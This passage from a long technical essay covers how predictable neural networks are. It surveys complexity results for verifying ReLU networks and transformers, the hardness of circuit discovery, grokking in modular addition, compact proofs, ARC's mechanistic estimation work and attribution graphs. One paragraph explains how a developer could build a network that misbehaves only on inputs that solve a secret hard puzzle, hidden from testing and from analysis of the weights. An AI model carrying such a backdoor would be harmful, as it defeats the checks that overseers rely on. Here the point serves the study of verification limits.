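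For rule 110, the one proven case of irreducibility, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simplification whose future is completely predictable, but it keeps almost no information. It records only whether a block contains the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. They found a more informative simplification of a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate any other automaton. The simplified version has four states and never changes, yet it correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure. However, the original design left part of the rule table undefined, and they obtained this result after filling the gaps with an instruction to leave the cell as it is.

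These examples show that an irreducible system can still have simple laws at a higher level. Wolfram already allows for this with his exception for pockets of reducibility, so the remaining dispute is whether the simple laws describe anything interesting. For the automata, the answer varies from rule to rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost all automata can be simplified in some way if the blocks are large enough, though part of their evidence consists of forbidden sequences like the one in rule 110.

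Their method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. It relies on the same rule applying everywhere and at every step, which makes any automaton highly repetitive on a large scale. A transformer's layers have different weights, so someone looking for higher-level laws in a network has to find out which information each layer can discard, and this may differ between layers.

### Checking a property for every input

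Computer scientists have proved much more definite results about universal claims, such as the claim that a network never produces a certain output. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for checking such claims, and proved that checking them is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but as far as anyone knows, finding one can take exponentially long. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would yield efficient methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

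A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a list of conditions on variables that can be 0 or 1, such as "*x*₁ is 1, or *x*₂ is 1, or *x*₃ is 0". The unit

*u* = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

outputs 1 if this condition is violated and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each of *m* conditions, the output

*y* = ReLU(1 − *u*₁ − *u*₂ − … − *u*ₘ)

is 1 if the input satisfies all the conditions and 0 if it violates any. To run the network on one input is trivial. But to know whether it ever outputs 1, we have to know whether any combination of zeros and ones satisfies the whole list. That is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try.

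Verification is still possible for some networks despite this result. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. NP-completeness means that a method that is always correct will probably be very slow on some networks, but not necessarily on all of them.

Transformers raise further difficulties because their inputs vary in length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that accept or reject a text but do not generate any. They ask whether a given transformer accepts any text. Many practical questions have this form. For instance, checking that a spam filter blocks every message containing certain words means checking whether it accepts any such message.

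Most of the proofs use hard attention, in which each token reads only from the tokens with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax attention, which mixes information from all tokens in different proportions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, use an especially simple kind, in which each token reads from exactly one other. The answer depends heavily on such assumptions:

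| Assumptions | Difficulty of finding out whether the transformer accepts any text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, texts of any length, unlimited precision | Undecidable: no program answers correctly for every transformer | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same, but the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Texts of at most *n* tokens, with difficulty measured against *n* | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
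| Texts of at most *n* tokens, with difficulty measured against the number of digits in *n* | NEXPTIME-complete: provably takes more than polynomial time | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Numbers with a fixed number of digits, texts of any length | Decidable, but at least as hard as the previous case | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Each token reads from exactly one other, texts of any length | EXPSPACE-complete: doubly exponential time, on standard assumptions | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

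The undecidability proof turns a tiling puzzle into a transformer. The puzzle is to determine whether tiles can be laid so that neighbouring tiles always match, and the transformer accepts a text only if it describes a correct layout. A program that could always tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one text could also solve every puzzle of this type, which is known to be impossible. The proof requires texts of unlimited length and numerical precision that increases with text length. Real models have neither, so the problem is decidable for them, at least in principle.

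The last row of the table shows that a problem can be decidable and still be infeasible to solve in general. Bergsträßer and colleagues give an example of a transformer that accepts only texts listing the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter and a separator, with rules about which letters may follow each other. Every accepted text has 96 symbols. With 20-digit numbers, the program is only moderately larger, but the accepted texts have about 23 million symbols. More elaborate constructions require texts whose length is doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. Someone who tests such a transformer on texts of ordinary length will see it reject all of them.

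Bergsträßer and colleagues also examine how compactly transformers can express things. One way to make a network understandable is to rewrite it in a more transparent form, such as a finite automaton, which is essentially a flow chart of states. They prove that for some transformers the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger, so it is no more of a shortcut than a lookup table. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, so there is no efficient general way to confirm that a simplified model agrees with the original everywhere.

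### Finding circuits

Researchers who work from the bottom up hope to avoid searching through inputs by finding the parts of the network responsible for a behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse the complexity of finding these parts in networks made only of MLP layers. They define a circuit as a subset of neurons, and call it sufficient if it still produces the full network's output when all other neurons are removed.

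Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which have to match the network only on known inputs, from global ones, which have to match it on every possible input. Deciding whether a network has a local sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete. The global version is harder because even checking a candidate circuit involves all possible inputs, whereas a local candidate can be checked with a forward pass. They suggest that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set and then fails on other inputs.

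Slight variants of the task are often hard too, such as finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set whose activations transfer a behaviour when copied from one run into another. For sufficient circuits, the difficulty persists even in networks with few layers, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. These results rest on the standard assumption that no efficient methods exist for NP-complete problems and a few related ones.

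Some less ambitious questions can be answered efficiently. One can quickly find neurons that are active on every input in one set and inactive on every input in another. One can also quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, meaning a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. If neurons are removed one by one in a fixed order, the output is unchanged at first and has presumably changed by the time none remain, so at some point removing one more neuron must change it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 forward passes. However, the resulting circuit may include many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think that a widely used automated method, which goes through components one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the behaviour, gives useful results because it solves roughly this easier problem.

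These theorems concern how hard it is to *find* an explanation, unlike the results on universal claims. A network may contain a very small circuit that nobody can find efficiently. Its behaviour could still be resultant, since undiscovered shortcuts count too, but a circuit that nobody can find is of little use for bottom-up understanding.

### One forward pass and a long rollout

The theorems so far concern questions about networks. Others concern what a network itself can compute, which differs sharply between a forward pass and a rollout. Because the number of layers is fixed, most of the extra computation for a longer text happens in parallel rather than in sequence.

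The corresponding class of problems is called TC⁰. It contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can compare the number of active inputs with a threshold and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. As *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recounts, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that transformers with saturated attention, which divides attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens, can solve only problems in this class. Stricter assumptions give stronger limits. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Hahn that transformers with hard attention cannot even compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in a text is odd or even.

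Suppose someone lines up five cups of different colours and follows a long list of instructions, each of which swaps two cups. To work out the final order in one pass, a transformer would have to combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. Most complexity theorists believe that this problem is outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer covered by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem can solve it for lists of every length, although a large enough one could handle lists up to a certain length.

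In a rollout the task is easy, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and then needs only the latest order and the next instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved, for a somewhat idealised transformer, that rollouts of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Rollouts can't solve more than this because a computer can run the transformer, and they can solve all of these problems because the transformer can write out the steps of the computer's calculation as text.

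If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as is widely believed, these results imply that some rollouts have final answers that no fixed-depth transformer could produce in one pass. Predicting those answers from the prompt alone will require either many successive steps or a very different method.

With no limit on the length of a rollout, transformers can compute anything a computer can. Earlier proofs assumed unlimited precision, and in 2026 Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin published a proof for softmax attention. No program can therefore tell, for every transformer and prompt, whether the rollout will end, because such a program would also solve the halting problem for computers, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This result also requires that the model can look back on an unlimited amount of text. A model with a limited context window that always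 picks the most probable token must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a program can determine whether its rollout ends, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### Parallel speed, worst cases and irreducibility

Discussions of whether networks are predictable sometimes conflate three questions: how much using many processors can speed up a calculation, how hard a type of problem is in the worst case, and whether a particular process has a shortcut.

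Parallel computing makes a calculation finish sooner without reducing the number of operations. Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, even if enough processors add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. If the numbers are arbitrary, there is no shortcut, because every one of them affects the total. The calculations in a forward pass are also largely parallel, which is why graphics processors can run transformers so fast. The bound on a forward pass's computing power therefore doesn't imply that someone could predict its output with fewer operations. Conversely, a process that seems to require one step after another may have a shortcut, as rule 90 does.

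Worst-case hardness concerns how the work grows over a family of problems. A forward pass counts as easy in this sense, because the work grows only moderately with the size of the network and the text. It could still be irreducible if nobody could produce the same outputs with appreciably less work. The R pentomino, Bedau's main example of weak emergence, also takes a computer very little work to simulate.

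A problem can also be hard in general but easy in a particular case. Suppose every condition in the satisfiability network above can be satisfied by setting one of its variables to 1, like *x*₁ in the example. Then setting all the variables to 1 satisfies the whole list, so we know without searching that the network outputs 1 for at least one input.

The question closest to weak emergence is how much computation it takes to produce a given transformer's outputs. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* treats this question as a separate line of research from the study of which functions transformers can compute. A theorem about all transformers of a certain size would still not settle whether one with particular weights has a faster equivalent, such as the merged table that replaces a network without ReLUs.

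### Applying the theorems to one trained network

A worst-case theorem shows only that some networks in a family are hard to analyse. The proofs usually construct these networks by encoding a hard computational problem in the weights, and gradient descent on ordinary text may never produce anything like them. The theorems also strictly imply nothing about a single network with a limited input length, because complexity theory measures how difficulty grows across infinitely many cases, and whether one such network ever produces a certain output is a single yes-or-no question with a fixed answer.

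Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find. They think the evidence so far points the other way, because existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that do not match the model's behaviour. But this evidence is equally compatible with trained networks having a helpful structure that current methods fail to use. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes connecting worst-case results with the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

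The theorems matter more when someone has a reason to create a hard case. The satisfiability construction shows that a developer could build a network that misbehaves only on inputs that solve a difficult puzzle, and keep the solution secret. Testing would be very unlikely to reveal the problem, and no known method could reliably rule it out from the weights alone. The argument that ordinary training makes networks easy to analyse would not apply, because this network was deliberately built to be hard to analyse.

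The theorems also imply that, unless NP-complete problems have efficient solutions, no method can be fast, always give an answer and always be right for every ReLU network. Researchers therefore give up one of these aims or narrow the question. Sälzer and colleagues note that existing tools for verifying transformers are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to confirm a property that holds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) addresses only whether a model's answer stays the same when one given input changes slightly, and how large the changes can be before the answer might differ. A proof that the answer stays the same covers infinitely many inputs around that one example, but a claim about all inputs would need a different argument that relies on something particular to the trained network.

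## Shortcut derivations found in small trained networks

For a few very small networks, researchers have found arguments that predict the network's behaviour from features of its particular trained weights. They can also run such a network on every possible input, or on billions of random ones, and compare the results with the prediction. Small networks therefore offer the most direct tests of whether behaviour is weakly emergent or resultant.

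### Modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. Given two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, it had to output the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and it is one of Havlík's examples of an ability that nobody could deduce from the neurons.

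From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and the attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
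sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The last weights give every candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. The network needs no separate step for taking the remainder, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

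The arithmetic is easy to follow on a clock with seven hours. Let *a* be 5 and *b* be 4, so that the correct answer is 2. With *k* = 1, each hour is about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities turn these into a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The candidates then receive the following scores:

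| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the neighbours of the correct answer score almost as high as the correct answer itself. Adding a second frequency widens the gap from 0.38 to 1.60. The network with 113 hours used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

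If this account is right, the network's scores should be sums of five cosines. Nanda and colleagues fitted one coefficient per frequency and found that the formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency closely matched the neuron's activity. Replacing all 433 with these expressions raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

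A forward pass through this network takes roughly half a million operations. Adding five cosines for each of 113 candidates takes one or two thousand if the cosines come from a table. To get only the answer, one can add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. The network's individual answers are therefore resultant to the extent that the formula holds. But the formula is approximate, and it does not show whether the unexplained 5% ever changes an answer. Nanda and colleagues knew the network's accuracy because they had run it on every pair.

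Nanda and colleagues' analysis also helps explain grokking. They removed the same frequencies from copies of the network saved earlier in training and found that the circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low during this time because the memorised answers interfered. It jumped when weight decay, a part of the training rule that shrinks all weights, removed the memorised answers. However, the researchers had no way to predict when the jump would come.

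### Other circuits for the same task

Later studies also found the circle in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) finds periodic features in networks that add as many as five numbers, and reports that grokking weakens as the number of inputs grows.

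Not every network that adds correctly uses these identities. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found other algorithms in models without attention. In one, which Zhong and colleagues named the "pizza", the network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies in the right direction, but it falls close to the centre when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so the network must rely on other frequencies for such pairs. Two networks can therefore give the same answers using different algorithms, and a researcher who has explained one still has to examine the weights of the other.

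Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a single operation from the same set. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis to networks that learn to combine such operations. They proposed that the networks represent each operation as a matrix and combine operations by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on rearrangements and arrived at a different explanation, in which neurons sort the rearrangements by simple properties, such as where a particular card ends up. Both explanations had experimental support, so researchers needed a stricter way to judge how much of a network an explanation covers.

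### From an explanation to a guaranteed bound

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed such a test by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

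The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input is 19, 21, 5 and 20, then 21 gets about 73% of the attention, 20 gets 21%, 19 gets 6% and 5 gets practically none, so 21 receives the highest score. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and inputs made up entirely of such numbers are roughly 0.01% of the total.

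Each proof consists of a program and an argument. The program calculates a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of operations the program needs. A program that always returns zero gives a very short but useless proof. A program that tries every input gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is as long as the full simulation.

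Gross and colleagues designed 102 proof strategies, most of which fall between these extremes. The following are averages over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
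| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average of what the numbers contribute. The network therefore does no worse on an input with several different smaller numbers than on the worst input in which those smaller numbers are all the same. If the network is right on the simple inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on the mixed ones. The program can therefore cover all 16.8 million inputs without running most of them, which by these estimates takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

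To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues bounded parts of the network separately and assumed the worst case for each, which can make the overall bound much too loose. Suppose one part contributes −*y* to a score and another contributes *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases, −10 and 0, gives a lower bound of −10. The refinement in the table reduces this looseness by moving the average effect of the shared quantity from one part to the other before finding the worst cases. In this example, that restores the correct total of 0.

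The tightness of the bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the shorter proofs treat the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number attended to. The same proof strategy tended to guarantee a higher accuracy for networks where this was closer to the truth.

The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern. The attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together, and a simplified version of the product was quite accurate. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, the largest error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude greater than the real one, which made the bound worthless. A hundred random errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10, because most cancel, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many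 networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

For these networks, an accuracy of at least 95% is a resultant property. Deriving the other 4.6 percentage points required the full simulation, although a better strategy might derive some of them without it. The networks are far simpler than language models, yet even for them Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter treatment of the copying step.

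*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations in general, because more accurate and simpler explanations yield better proofs. Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross applied the test to the networks for combining group operations, whose workings were disputed. Neither of the earlier explanations gave them a useful bound, but a more complete account that partly reconciled the two did so for many of the networks they trained.

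### Estimating averages without running the network

Gross and colleagues suggest handling patternless errors by accepting estimates that are usually right instead of requiring guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported their work, has made this its main programme. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, using explanations written in mathematics instead of ordinary language.

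ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses random sampling as the standard for these estimates. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computing power. Such an explanation could just contain the answer, so ARC requires a single explanation to work for a range of randomly chosen questions. This resembles the requirement that a shortcut be general and no longer than the weights it replaces. ARC's standard is harder to meet than the one for compact proofs, which were compared with running every input.

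ARC also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the word, but the idea is that the algorithm must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with *n* yes-or-no inputs gives an estimated average output of 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. To justify a higher estimate, the algorithm would have to find a reason in the network's structure for the output to be 1 on other inputs too.

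Knowing the structure should help most with rare events. Suppose a disaster occurs only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of the disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, whereas observing the disaster itself would take around 10¹⁸ samples. ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as large and as opaque as the network. Such a derivation could show that a property is resultant without helping anyone understand the network better.

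ARC's main success so far concerns MLPs with random weights, as networks have when training begins. The simplest case is a single ReLU unit whose input *z* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of ReLU(*z*) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling would take about 340,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.001. A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, each making a small contribution, so its mean follows from theirs and its values are also roughly normally distributed. One can therefore apply similar formulas layer by layer, without choosing any particular input.

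The approximation gets worse as small departures from the bell curve accumulate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) corrects for these departures with quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation. In a network with *n* units per layer, tracking them up to order *K* leaves a mean squared error proportional to 1/*n*ᴷ when *n* is large.

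Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, their best method needs about 1/*n* as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four, between 10 and 100 times. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because they had not optimised the program.

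The method did especially well on rare events. Sampling with *N* runs becomes worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below 1/*N*. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, the method had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than this limit.

The average output of a wide, shallow random network is thus resultant to a good approximation, although finding its output on one particular input may still require running it. Training makes the problem harder because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, specific high-order departures from the bell curve can become important in a trained network, and the method ignores most of them. An algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* adds results for other random problems, but these involve no learned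 structure either. In late 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained.

Trained transformers with one to four layers provide some evidence of shortcut derivations. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that use the weights estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. Sampling methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still.

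In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve its estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, the first phase used random MLPs with 256 units per layer and a depth of 32. These are much deeper than the networks on which Wu and colleagues did best. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks.

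### AlgZoo

To test the limits of existing methods, ARC published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes them and reports attempts to explain three recurrent networks, which process a sequence one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step. The task of all three is to output the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest of the three has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC's analysis led to a version with simpler weights that is always right. After reading *x*₀ and *x*₁, its two neurons contain

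*p* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀)
*q* = ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁).

The network gives the first position the score *p* − *q* and the second the score *q* − *p*. For the numbers 3 and 5, *p* is 2 and *q* is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network picks the first position, which holds the 3. Since *p* − *q* always equals *x*₁ − *x*₀, the network picks the smaller number for every unequal pair.

The trained network does nearly the same. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is a weighted difference of the inputs. In two of the regions the two weights should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000 with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The network's accuracy is therefore resultant.

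The second network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Because it has so many regions, ARC wasn't satisfied with checking them one by one. But some regions are almost mirror images of each other, and ARC used these symmetries to roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network.

The third network has 432 weights, 16 neurons and an accuracy of 95.3% on sequences of ten numbers. ARC identified the roles of several neurons. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if all were negative), and another stores how far the latest number exceeded it. After the numbers 2 and 5, these neurons contain about 2 and 3, and the first neuron adds them at the next step to get the new maximum, 5. Other neurons track the largest number with one position left out, which helps to find the second-largest.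 ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate but needs 22 neurons.

But only five of the trained network's 16 neurons have such simple connections, and most of the others are densely interconnected. ARC could not turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of the accuracy, and it would consider matching the efficiency of sampling on this network a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the network takes only about 6,000 operations, so 60 million operations are enough for 10,000 runs, which estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

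ARC's failure to find a shortcut derivation of the 432-weight network's accuracy is only weak evidence that none exists. ARC says researchers have spent far more effort on partly understanding very large models than on fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC's conjecture implies that a derivation as efficient as sampling exists, but nobody has shown that the conjecture holds for trained networks in general.

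A shortcut might also exist without anyone being able to find it in the weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code except what the program does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a member of the organisation, infers that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and proposes recording structure as training adds it to the network. Its author acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

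### Deriving features from the training objective

Many sets of weights would let a network do modular addition. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn to use sines and cosines, and they derived the form of this solution before looking at any weights.

Their derivation uses the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong answer, measured on the input where the gap is smallest. Making all the weights larger can widen this gap, so margins can only be compared fairly between networks whose weights have the same overall size. If training includes a very small penalty on large weights, a network with the lowest loss has the largest possible margin for the overall size of its weights.

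A classifier with two weights shows how a training objective can determine a solution in advance. Suppose the classifier scores an input as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, must give the example (2, 1) a positive score, and must satisfy *w*₁² + *w*₂² = 1. Many pairs of weights meet these requirements, including (1, 0), which gives a score of 2. Only one pair, about (0.89, 0.45), gives the highest possible score of √5, or about 2.24. If the objective is to maximize the score, someone who knows the example can calculate these weights without training the classifier.

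Morwani and colleagues solved a much harder problem of this type for a simplified network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. They proved that if such a network has the largest possible margin on modular addition, each neuron's weights follow cosine waves of a single frequency. Squaring produces the products used to compute the sum, because the square of cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) contains the term 2 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) + cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)). Neurons with shifted waves can cancel the terms that don't depend on *a* + *b*. Morwani and colleagues obtained a similar result for other groups, where the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had described replace the waves.

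The theorem also requires the network to use every frequency. The seven-hour clock suggests why. It has only three distinct frequencies, and with all three, the correct answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, so no wrong answer is closer than the others. But the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of its 56 frequencies, so the theorem does not describe it exactly. The theorem also concerns the best possible network and does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it. For now, finding out which frequencies a particular transformer will use requires training it. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* describes a full theoretical account of how transformers do modular addition as still a challenge.

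## Partial explanations and higher-level regularities in large language models

Researchers can reconstruct some of the steps behind a large language model's outputs, one output at a time, but nobody has derived such a model's answers from its weights the way researchers did for modular addition. Even a correct reconstruction may not show that anyone could have known the output without running the model.

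### How researchers build an attribution graph

In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method for drawing the steps between a prompt and the next token as a diagram, called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

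Because most neurons are polysemantic, the team first trains a substitute for the MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. It receives what goes into an MLP layer and has to produce what comes out. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitated output of layer *ℓ* is

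*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = Σ *W*(*k*→*ℓ*) *a*(*k*), summed over all layers *k* up to *ℓ*,

where *a*(*k*) lists the activations of the features at layer *k* and *W*(*k*→*ℓ*) contains the weights with which they write to layer *ℓ*. Training penalises both errors and active features, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

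The replacement model combines the original attention layers with the transcoder. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement's most probable token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

A model whose output matches the original's half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the team builds a corrected copy for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's approximation of it, and add these differences to the copy as error terms. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run, and do the same with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The copy then gives exactly the original's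 output, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was. For example, if an MLP layer adds 7 to some number and the features account for 4, the error term supplies the other 3, and if the features accounted for nothing, it would supply all 7.

With attention fixed, features affect each other by simple addition. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*),

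which is the activation of *s* times the weight that connects the two. These contributions are the lines of the graph. Its points are the features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Since even a short prompt can give millions of lines, a program removes the points with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Finally, the researchers label the remaining features by looking at texts on which they are active, and group similar ones by hand.

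### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates a group of features that makes the names of capitals more likely, and this group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

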